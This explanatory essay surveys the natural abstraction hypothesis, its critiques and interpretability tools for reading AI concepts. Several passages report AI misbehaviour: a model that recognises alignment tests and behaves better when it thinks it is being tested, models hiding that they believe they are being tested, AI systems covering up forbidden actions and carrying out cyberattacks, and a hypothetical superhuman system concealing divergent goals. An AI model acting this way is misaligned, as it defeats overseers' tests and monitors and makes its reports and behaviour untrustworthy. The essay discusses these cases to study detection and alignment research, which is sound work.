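# Theories of natural abstraction: testing them on existing minds and predicting the concepts of superhuman AI

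## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds learn roughly the same concepts when they observe the same world. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and its best-known advocate is the independent researcher John Wentworth. If the hypothesis is right, a person, a crow and a computer program that all have to deal with trees will each form something close to the concept of a tree, even if no one teaches it to them.

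In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some of the information about it and discards the rest. Describing a wheel atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a mechanic gets by with its radius, its weight and how fast it turns. An abstraction is natural if a wide range of learning systems would come to use it in the same environment. Many possible summaries are not natural. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan brought up an old philosophers' example of an object that consists of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of somebody's hat. One could summarise that object too, but there seems to be little reason to do so.

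### A gas in a box

In Wentworth's standard example, the molecules of a gas behave like tiny billiard balls that bounce off one another and the walls without friction. An observer measures each molecule's position and velocity very precisely but not perfectly, then tries to predict what happens next.

A small error in one ball's direction makes it strike the next ball slightly off centre, so the second ball leaves with a larger error. If the balls have radius R and sit a distance L apart, each collision multiplies the error by roughly L/2R. At a spacing of ten ball-widths, the error grows tenfold per collision, so an initial error of a billionth of a degree reaches about ten degrees after ten collisions. Measuring the initial direction a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only three collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second.

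Mathematicians call this kind of error growth chaos. Collisions conserve the total energy, and the number of balls and the volume of the box are fixed, so errors in measuring these three quantities do not grow. The observer can therefore still predict anything that depends only on them, even far into the future. For everything else, the best available forecast spreads probability over all the arrangements of the balls that fit those three numbers. The ideal gas law taught in school uses the same information, expressed as pressure, temperature and volume.

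This depends little on who the observer is. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth points out that even a superintelligence would measure with limited precision, so it would track the energy and make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist. Wentworth adds the condition that the billiard-ball model is a good model of the gas. A real room has draughts, and anyone who cares about them needs a longer summary.

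### Bits, latents and representations

Generalizing the gas example takes a little mathematics. A probability distribution lists the possible states of something and gives each a probability. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

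Suppose someone flips two fair coins in secret. Each coin has one bit of entropy and the pair has two. Their mutual information is zero, because seeing one coin would tell you nothing about the other. The flipper then truthfully tells you that the coins landed the same way up. Only two possibilities remain, both heads or both tails, so the pair's entropy falls to one bit. You have learned how the coins relate but nothing about how either one landed, so each coin still has one bit of entropy, and the mutual information is now 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

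Chaos has a similar effect on the observer of the gas. The early measurements still carry a lot of information about the later state, but that information is about how the leading digits of the positions and velocities relate to digits far down the decimal expansion. It is useless for forecasting where the balls will be because nobody measured those far digits.

Wentworth argues that this fragility is the normal case. Suppose a function has a million yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, and a coin flip decides the output for each combination of inputs. For nearly all such functions, someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the inputs has only about 2^−50 bits of information about the output, which is almost none. Real observers never know every input, so they can only predict the outputs of the unusual functions that most inputs barely affect. Wentworth suggests that useful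 concepts come from these functions too.

Wentworth gives no general definition of which functions count as "insensitive". Staying constant over time is not enough, as a commenter under the post showed with a row of coins and a rule that only ever turns over an even number of them at once. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, but someone who has seen all but one of the coins cannot tell which it is. Energy is different, because measuring most of a gas is enough to estimate the energy of the whole.

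Observables are the parts of the world whose values a model has to predict, such as thermometer readings at two ends of a room. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that the model posits to explain the observables. Here, temperature is a latent that explains why the two readings rise and fall together. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move at one end barely helps you predict how they move at the other. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* uses latents to represent a mind's concepts mathematically, and Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" builds on this kind of independence. A mind's ontology is its full set of concepts.

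For AI systems, the minds in question are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. Researchers can read every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean.

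### The three claims

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and split it into three claims.

The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems the information relevant "far away" fits into a summary much smaller than the system. "Far away" can mean later in time, as with the gas, or somewhere else. An engineer designing a circuit describes a resistor by the relation between voltage and current, because the jostling of its molecules affects distant parts of the circuit only through that relation. An experimenter studying the speed of a sled on a slope has to control perhaps a dozen of the billions of things that might conceivably affect it. A water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but as Wentworth said on AXRP, six numbers give its position and orientation, with a few more if the lid moves.

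The second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, but by the 2022 interview the claim had weakened to "for the most part". The weaker version is easier to believe. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, which seems about as natural as a concept can be, so there may well be other natural concepts that nobody has come up with yet. On this version, most human concepts are natural, but a more capable system could have natural concepts that people lack.

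The third claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Some minds may still lack some concepts. People who have always lived on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface may have no concept of trees. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and this one as closer to mathematics. He thinks people should eventually prove theorems about it, using experiments to find out which theorems are worth proving.

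Abstractability can hold even if convergence fails, because two minds could each find a short and accurate summary of the same system but divide the system into different concepts. The sled example shows that a short summary exists, but not that there is only one good one.

On the podcast, Wentworth argued for convergence from how babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images made of a million black or white pixels, and a learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would have to be told, for nearly every one, whether it shows an apple. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must already have strong expectations about which groupings are worth a word. Natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from. The argument that babies have such expectations seems right to me, since it rests on arithmetic. The explanation for them is weaker, because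 a baby and its parents also have the same kind of brain. If the expectations come from the brain rather than the world, we could conclude nothing about machines from them.

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) is a more modest rival that allows for this sort of worry. It proposes that minds arrive at the same abstractions the way sharks and dolphins arrived at the same body shape, through similar pressures in similar surroundings. This convergence can be real and useful but still break down when the architecture or the training changes. The two hypotheses may be hard to tell apart in today's systems, and they differ most in their predictions about systems unlike any that exist now.

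### What would follow for AI

People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up. In the terms above, human values are a function of human latents. This makes it hard to write down what people want in a form a machine could use, since nobody knows how to define "tree" in terms of particles, let alone "person".

If the hypothesis is true, much of the difficulty goes away, because researchers could expect to find representations of familiar concepts inside a neural network, even one far more capable than they are. They could then tell roughly which concepts the network is using. They might also direct it by finding its representation of what they want and making that its goal. Researchers already do a crude version of this with activation steering, adding a chosen pattern to a network's activations to push its output towards a particular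 subject.

Even on the optimistic view, this has limits. The concept of justice probably depends a good deal on human instincts and history, so it is much less likely to be a natural abstraction than the concept of a tree, which depends mostly on trees. A system can also have a concept without caring about it. If its goal were to put a strawberry on a plate, it might understand perfectly what that means and still wreck the kitchen to do it.

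The consequences are worse if natural abstraction fails badly. Wentworth sketches such a world in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), which compares his outlook with that of the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People build superhuman systems that pursue goals, and those systems have ontologies so alien that nobody can translate human concepts into them faithfully. Humans then have almost no bargaining power unless the systems are aligned with human interests, and the concepts needed to state those interests do not translate. Wentworth calls the story oversimplified, but it shows why it matters whether natural abstraction holds.

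### The missing evidence

The limited evidence comes from people, some animals and current AI models. People pick up one another's concepts quickly, and many of those concepts keep working far from where people formed them. Newton's second law, for example, holds on the Moon. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that a few studies had found more similar representations in powerful AI models than in weak ones. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL have since questioned what such similarity scores mean (*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, EPFL, 2026). The models also learn largely from text that people wrote and pictures that people took, so some of their agreement with people, and with one another, may come from that data.

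The hypothesis matters most for AI systems that are superhuman in general, but nobody can yet examine such a system, so none of the evidence comes from them. Some AI systems already outdo people in particular fields, but Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) still described superintelligence as hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for when it has arrived. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a company statement from autumn 2026, likewise treats it as something developers are approaching.

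A short explainer for newcomers to AI safety, published in October 2024, proposed a way around this. Researchers would first test theories of natural abstraction against the data they have, then use the most successful ones to predict what will happen in superhuman systems. One easy but not very interesting prediction about the gas example is that any system that forecasts gases over long periods will track their energy. A more useful theory would also cover concepts whose physics nobody has worked out, including ones that people do not have.

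The proposal came with the admission that the theory was far from developed enough for either step and that the field lacked even a good technical definition of a natural abstraction, which is why the explainer stated the hypothesis only informally. Candidate definitions did exist. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, an index of posts on the forum where much of this work appears, dates a mathematical account of natural latents to December 2023 and another, on latents that stay stable across ontologies, to September 2025.

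Wentworth's own plan from 2021 is similar. It calls for training various systems in various environments, seeing which abstractions they learn, building a theory that fits, and then testing the theory on new cases. He hoped to produce an "abstraction thermometer", a procedure that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them out in a standard form. Applied to the real world, it should find abstractions that people recognise. A list of the abstractions available in an environment would not be enough to predict which of them a given system will learn. Predicting a superhuman system's concepts would therefore also require the theorems about learners, and in 2021 Wentworth was unsure what those theorems should say. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers are working on natural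 abstractions.

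## The case for having a theory before superhuman systems exist, and the case against

The case for building a theory first is that it is dangerous for researchers to wait until a superhuman system exists and then look inside it.

1. Many plans for making a powerful AI safe involve reading its internal concepts or pointing it at one of them. These plans only work if people can match its concepts to their own.
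2. Methods that learn to find a concept from human-labelled examples can only be checked on concepts that people have.
3. If the system's concepts do not match ours, people may discover this only once it is in use, when it is too late to correct.
4. People therefore need a forecast of its concepts before it exists, and that forecast has to rest on more than a trend line through weaker systems.

### Plans that need matching concepts

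Wentworth's plan for AI alignment depends heavily on its first step, which is to understand abstraction and agency well enough to do interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) with tools that keep working on new systems. He writes about the plan around the end of each year, most recently in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. After the first step, researchers would look through an AI's concepts for a good target, meaning something people would be glad to have it pursue. Finally, they would "retarget the search". The idea is that a capable system contains a general process that takes a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. If the goal is a separate component, engineers could replace it with the target they found and leave the search process unchanged.

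This plan could go wrong if the researchers picked a concept that resembled their target in every test but differed from it elsewhere, because a very effective search would then be directed at the wrong goal. The plan also assumes that the search can be cleanly separated from the goal, and there is no obvious reason a network would be structured that way. Wentworth presents the plan as the middle of a range of possible plans. He works on natural abstraction because he thinks the other plans that might work also get stuck on it.

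Some safety proposals do not need an AI's concepts to match human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) considers giving an agent an ontology that contains only fundamental physics, so that it would struggle to model human psychology and manipulate people. This design relies on a mismatch, but its designers would still have to know which concepts the agent would learn. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real-world use, even in situations unlike their training. But he also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down chances to gain power. The more reassuring plans therefore seem to require matching concepts, though perhaps not every plan that could work does.

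### What labels can check

The simplest tool for finding a concept in a network is the linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher gets the network to process cats in many contexts, averages the activations and gets, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction, and the researcher can measure how far any new activation points that way. But someone first has to identify which examples are about cats, which is impossible to do for a concept that no human has.

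Human labels also cause problems with familiar concepts. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a probe meant to find what a model believes may instead find the model's estimate of what its user believes. The two agree whenever the user is right. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the model's belief is more accurate than the user's, but human labels are least trustworthy in those cases.

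Some methods try to do without labels, while others train on easy questions that people can answer, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. A February 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* stress-tested both approaches on data designed to capture realistic difficulties. A method without labels could in principle pick out a concept that has no name, and researchers could then check whether it predicts what the model does on new inputs. UK AISI also suggests trying interpretability tools on superhuman chess programs and on biology models, which may already contain concepts people lack. The second step of the argument is therefore right about labels, but other checks are possible.

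### Finding out too late

Wentworth's bad scenario in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* includes a reason testing might fail. A clever system with alien concepts would realise that its goals were bound to diverge from people's, and would have an incentive to hide this until it no longer needed to.

A milder case has already occurred. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 position piece by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

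Both sides can use this example. The behavioural tests missed the problem, but researchers caught it in an audit before release, without a theory of abstraction. But they needed to know what to look for, and "this is a test" is a concept people already have. A system that hid its intentions behind a concept people lacked would be harder to catch this way.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument about timing in 2025, when he wrote that interpretability has a chance to succeed before models reach an overwhelming level of power. How much the timing matters depends on how quickly dangerous systems arrive. If capabilities grow in small steps, a mismatch in one model could serve as a warning about the next, but a single large step might come without warning.

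Extrapolating a trend from existing models would be a poor substitute for a theory. Suppose each new model's concepts match human ones a little better than the last model's did. This could be because all good learners converge on the same concepts, or because the models learn from human data, in which case their concepts may diverge from ours once the models know more than people do. The trend alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation, but a theory that explained it might. A good theory would therefore be valuable, but this doesn't show that anyone can build one before superhuman systems exist.

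### Does engineering need theory first?

Wentworth makes a more general argument for theory in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. He claims that engineering typically works well in fields where people already understand the foundations, and that trial and error rarely gets far unless theory has already narrowed down what to try. If natural abstractions come from the world, the mathematics should also apply to ordinary physical systems, so theorists can test it on those without waiting for advanced AI.

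The steam engine counts against this view. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that for a long time people knew only that steam engines worked, and that trying to understand them led to thermodynamics. Neural networks have followed the same pattern so far. The natural reply is that engineers could learn from a boiler that exploded and build a better one, whereas a failure with a superhuman system might leave nobody able to try again. That reply bases the case for theory on the danger of finding out too late, more than on the general claim about engineering.

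The recent history of interpretability fits Wentworth's view better. In 2023 researchers began mapping combinations of neurons, called features, that seemed to correspond to concepts, including one for "God" in a network of 512 neurons. Astral Codex Ten reports that in large models, different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tools that extract such features. They expected classifiers built from the features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. Without a definition of a concept, it is hard to say which of two maps of a model's concepts is right.

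In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team regrets having judged its tools by how accurately a few features could reproduce a network's activations. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for the real goal, such as making a model stop noticing that it is in a test, and seeing whether a tool helps. A commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years would have ruled out their work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. That may well be true, but incremental work on existing models cannot by itself test a tool on the concepts of a system nobody has built.

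### How alien would a powerful AI's concepts be?

All this matters less if an AI's concepts are likely to match ours. Yudkowsky has written that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth guessed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024) that this belief accounted for most of the difference between their views. He wrote that a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable if natural abstraction basically fails, but he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%.

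Wentworth had earlier put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, though he was less sure about "human values" as a concept in its own right. By the end of 2024 he had lowered his estimate of the chance of a good outcome for humanity to below 50%, because he had largely given up hope that alignment research would soon settle on shared foundations and speed up. Concern about alien concepts had little to do with the change.

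Yudkowsky took a less absolute position in his reply to the 2024 post. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match with human concepts for actions and what things can be used for, and the worst match for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, people judge whether something is "easy to understand" partly by effort, but an AI may have nothing like effort and might instead sort problems by which kinds of method solve them. Even here, he thought a match was plausible. "Apple" and "gluon" are not reflective, but Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) are.

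The two largely agree about electrons, so finding that networks have a concept of trees would do little to settle their remaining disagreement. A theory could pass every test on physical objects and still fail on the concepts that a safety plan most needs.

A commenter gave what seems the best answer to Yudkowsky. Human values depend on human internals, but so does human behaviour, and a system that predicts people well has to model whatever drives them. Just as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes, knowing what people are trying to describe helps a system predict what they say about their ideals. The system could learn this without sharing human values or feelings. The argument is persuasive for systems that deal with people a great deal, but less so for choices no human has faced, because there is no behaviour to keep the AI's concept of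 human values accurate.

Another commenter argued that a truly alien ontology would also make an AI less dangerous, because a system that could not translate human concepts could not read human physics books and would have to redo centuries of experiments. This is a good argument against the most extreme scenario, but it does not apply to an AI that understands electrons perfectly well and has no good equivalent of human values.

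Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current machine learning can reliably point an AI at a chosen goal, even when the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth answered that he does not expect current methods to do this either, and gave retargeting the search as an example of a technique that might. Even a complete theory of abstraction would not solve that problem.

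### Getting on without a theory

Progress on the theory has been slow, partly because so few people work on it. Shallow Review estimates that it has one to ten full-time researchers. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three or four months trying to turn the theory into a product. They wanted to build an image editor that changed natural latents inside an image-generating network, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from its failure. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics produced nothing notable either.

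In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but says the next one has yet to be found, whether researchers start from the physical world or from trained networks. A commenter on the post compared the work to the Aristotelian science that Francis Bacon criticised for generalising too quickly from a few examples. On this view, researchers should study many particular concepts in detail and generalise slowly. The criticism is hard to dismiss while attempts at practical use have achieved so little.

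AI systems might speed up work on a theory. Wentworth expects to hand some of the work to them if time is short, but he thinks people's own understanding would still be the bottleneck, because they have to tell real progress from slop. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition of "concept", but it is much harder to check that the definition is the right one.

The same commenter doubted that the plan would work even with a finished theory. Concepts like love and humour, and the way people's values change as they learn more and reflect, may be natural for humans but not for AIs, because they depend on how human minds are built. A theory that correctly predicted this would be useful, but the prediction would be bad news for anyone who hoped to find the right target already inside an AI.

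People may be able to read networks without a theory of natural abstraction. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged the common belief that single neurons are mostly unreadable. The most famous unreadable neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread such cases. Each neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, which he calls its "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. The extra functions often grew out of the first. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

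A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, though he considers the work an important advance. If it holds up, reading today's models requires much less theory than many people feared. But these models learned from human writing, so we would expect their neurons to be readable whether or not the concepts are natural. For superhuman systems, the most interesting neurons may be the 2–4% that nobody yet understands. They could represent unfamiliar concepts, or ordinary ones that the tools fail to identify.

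The largest AI companies are also moving towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science. One reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can't rely as much on reading it. Translating internal activity into text has gone better than explaining networks fully, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translation, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable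 enough to be a primary defence.

This is a sensible way to deal with the models that companies are training now, and holding such work back until a theory arrives would be a mistake. But if superhuman systems come soon, people will have to use these tools on them, so it matters how well the tools would work on a concept that people lack.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives one of the model's activations and describes it in words. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation more similar to the original. The early descriptions are not insightful, but they become more informative as the similarity increases.

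*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that descriptions of a model's activations could reveal a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods, which was necessary because nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful or even understandable.

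Anthropic also published work in December 2025 on another tool of this kind, "activation oracles", which are language models that answer questions about their own activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. The lens outputs tokens, the words and fragments of words in the model's vocabulary, so a concept with no word could at best appear as several related words. A reader in 1800 who saw "breeding", "death" and "inheritance" would probably not have inferred the idea of natural selection.

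A tool that writes whole passages has a better chance of explaining an unfamiliar concept. People often explain new concepts in old words, and they can explain natural selection in about a paragraph. Wentworth has suggested that even when AIs use unfamiliar concepts, these will mostly be of a kind that people could use, at least until the hardware is so large that some concepts no longer fit in a human brain.

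Some concepts may have no short explanation. A commenter on Wentworth's plan gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. A simulation can reproduce that figure, but nobody can explain intuitively why it is not −96°C, because it depends on too many interactions at once. If an AI had a concept that summarised so many interactions, an accurate description of it might be too long for anyone to follow.

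The autoencoder could also mislead people because its two halves train together, so ordinary words in its descriptions might come to have meanings different from their usual ones. The second half would still rebuild the activation correctly, but a human reader would misunderstand the description. The findings about occupations and tests do not rule this out for stranger concepts, because people already had words for what the tool found in those cases.

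A poor reconstruction would suggest that the text had left something out, although the tool could also have been badly trained. Some researchers would rather coin new words for a model's concepts, but with either approach, a good reconstruction score is not enough to show that people have understood. One could test understanding by giving the description to a person who has never seen the activation and asking them to predict which new inputs will produce a similar one.

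## What a theory must specify before it can be tested

A theory of natural abstraction can fail a test only if it predicts something definite. Ideally, it would take an environment, a learner's limits (its senses, memory, available compute and training) and a level of capability, and predict which abstractions that learner will acquire. It would also estimate how closely the learner's version of each abstraction will match the theory's.

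This is easy for the gas in a box. Any observer who can forecast the gas over long periods will keep track of its energy, volume and number of balls. Someone could refute that claim by building a program that forecasts the gas as well as anyone can, but whose internal state gives no way of working out the energy.

Nobody has such a function for trees, let alone for people.

### The 2023 critique

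*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) gives the fullest account of what was missing. Jenner, Lang and Chan checked their reading of the theory with Wentworth in person, and concluded that people often conflated two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are, mathematically, functions of information that appears in many parts of a system. For example, a gear's speed of rotation is redundant because one can estimate it from the atoms in any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of a single atom can't be determined from distant patches.

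They divided each hypothesis into four claims:

- 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small body of information.
- 1b. The abstractions in it are roughly discrete, so they do not blend into one another.
- 1c. Most general-purpose systems can learn all of these abstractions, including ones they do not use now, unless a concept is too big for them.
- 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both use them.
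- 2a. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information.
- 2b. Redundant information has a precise definition. One candidate is whatever survives when someone repeatedly redraws parts of the system at random, given the rest. Another is the smallest latent that makes the parts independent.
- 2c. Most information in our universe is not redundant.
- 2d. This is because physical interactions are local, noisy and chaotic.

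In March 2023, no theorem implied any form of universality, so claims 1a to 1d rested on examples and intuition. No theorem supported 2c either. The mathematics gave some support to 2a, because two other plausible definitions of an abstraction both seemed to reduce to redundant information, but the arguments were only sketches. Wentworth said he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. He had also tried to prove that abstractions lead to an especially convenient family of probability distributions, but the proof was wrong, and he put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%.

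Wentworth once called it "basically proven" that a small summary captures the information relevant far away. Jenner, Lang and Chan objected that the theorems did not address how small the summary was, which was the point of the claim. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. The hypothesis may still be true, but in 2023 the only reason to believe it was the examples, and the theory lacked several things it needed before an experiment could test it.

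### Which variables?

All the definitions that Jenner, Lang and Chan examined start from a system already divided into parts. Whether information is redundant can depend on the choice of parts.

Suppose two particles of equal mass move along a line. Their positions X₁ and X₂ have a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The mutual information between two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so the positions share −½ log₂(0.19), or about 1.2 bits. A theorist might look for an abstraction behind this shared information, such as the rough location of the pair.

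A physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass, C = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and its separation, D = X₁ − X₂. This description loses no information, since X₁ = C + D/2 and X₂ = C − D/2. The covariance of C and D is half the difference between the variances of X₁ and X₂, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so C and D share no information, and the redundancy that gave us a reason to expect an abstraction is gone.

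Cruder changes to the description have similar effects. Adding a copy of a variable makes all the information in that variable redundant, and merging all the variables into one leaves no other variable for it to share information with.

Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so it makes no sense to use variables that each mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart. An animal's senses will not mix them that way either. Within one patch, the choice of description does not matter, because recoding a single variable leaves its mutual information with the others unchanged.

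Requiring variables to be local rules out the strangest divisions, but it doesn't determine which variables to use. One of the critique's co-authors replied that it is reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. Many small local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to a change that mixes the whole system.

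*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts determine its own, but it assumes that the two agents agree on some way to divide up what they observe. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the observations are grouped. For example, a thousand rolls of a biased die all carry information about the bias. If each roll counts as a separate observable, the theorem gives a poor guarantee, because the possible error grows with the number of observables. Grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 gives a much better guarantee.

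Theorists should state how they divide the environment before they see a test's results. Otherwise they could keep changing the division until it produced the abstraction they wanted.

### How far away, and how exactly?

Early results on natural abstraction described what happens at infinite distance. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem shows that as information passes along a chain, each piece is either conserved perfectly or lost completely in the limit.

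Real chains are finite. Suppose each player passes on a yes-or-no message and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The message carries about 0.56 bits of information about the original after ten steps, about 0.013 bits after a hundred, and none in the limit. Under a definition that uses only the limit, the message contains no natural abstraction, even though players near the start of the chain can learn a lot about the original from it.

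Most everyday concepts depend on information that matters nearby but is lost at great distances. In an example from Jenner, Lang and Chan, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. They also asked whether the levels of abstraction at finite distances are clearly separate or blend smoothly into one another. If they blend, a theory will have to specify a distance before it can identify any concepts.

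Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism and said he was already working on it. In a comment on *A rough and incomplete review*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's 2023 assessment of his work, Wentworth also said he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

The theory has since improved most in allowing for error. Under the 2025 theorems, if a latent meets the conditions to within a small number of bits, the conclusion also holds to within a small number of bits. A tester can therefore measure how far a real system departs from the ideal and work out what the theorems still guarantee. The theorems do not specify which distances matter to a particular learner, which would have to come from its goals and abilities.

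### Where does one concept end?

A gear's speed of rotation ω and temperature T are both redundant, and so is any mixture aω + bT, where a and b are fixed numbers. People have concepts of speed and temperature but no concept of "0.7 times the speed plus 0.3 times the temperature", and claim 1b is that other minds won't have one either.

Without this claim, a theory predicts very little. A network that tracked two odd mixtures of speed and temperature would have exactly the same information as one that tracked each separately, and a tester would have to count both as successes, even though temperature would be harder to find inside the first network. In 2023, the mathematics defined only the whole body of redundant information and did not divide it into concepts. The critique also mentions Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be so many very similar natural abstractions that they are of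 little use for alignment.

Wentworth relies heavily on discreteness, which he says is what gives the hypothesis non-trivial predictions about weaker or more specialised agents that may use only some of the natural abstractions. By the end of 2025 he reported partial progress. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the conditions for natural latents can sometimes pick out the separate pieces of a summary, such as the individual wires and transistors in a circuit. The method is to look for components of the overall summary that are themselves natural over different physical chunks of the system. A few examples where this works don't establish that the concepts in most environments are discrete.

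### Encoding and cost

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one network stores a concept and another stores a version scrambled by such a function, the two share as much information as possible, but in practice nobody could recover the concept from the scrambled version.

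A useful theory has to describe the form in which a learner will hold a concept, or at least how much work it should take to read the concept out. A tester might require, for instance, that a linear probe can find the concept, or that a small network with a fixed training budget can. Without some such requirement, the raw pixels of a digital photograph would count as having the concept of a tree, because they contain all the information anyone could extract from the photograph about whether it shows one.

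Wentworth accepted this in 2023 and said he had worked mainly on encoding over the previous month. At the end of 2025, he still listed the question of which representations are natural as one of the next bottlenecks.

How closely two concepts match can also depend on whether the test includes inputs designed to expose differences. An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about which photographs show apples. But as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* recounts, adding noise that people barely notice can make the classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand. When an image of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, it gained a dark outline, and the white of the cloud became snow. On ordinary photographs,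 both kinds of classifier might seem to have human concepts. A forecast that "the network will learn *apple*" therefore needs to specify which images the match should hold for, and whether they include images designed to break it.

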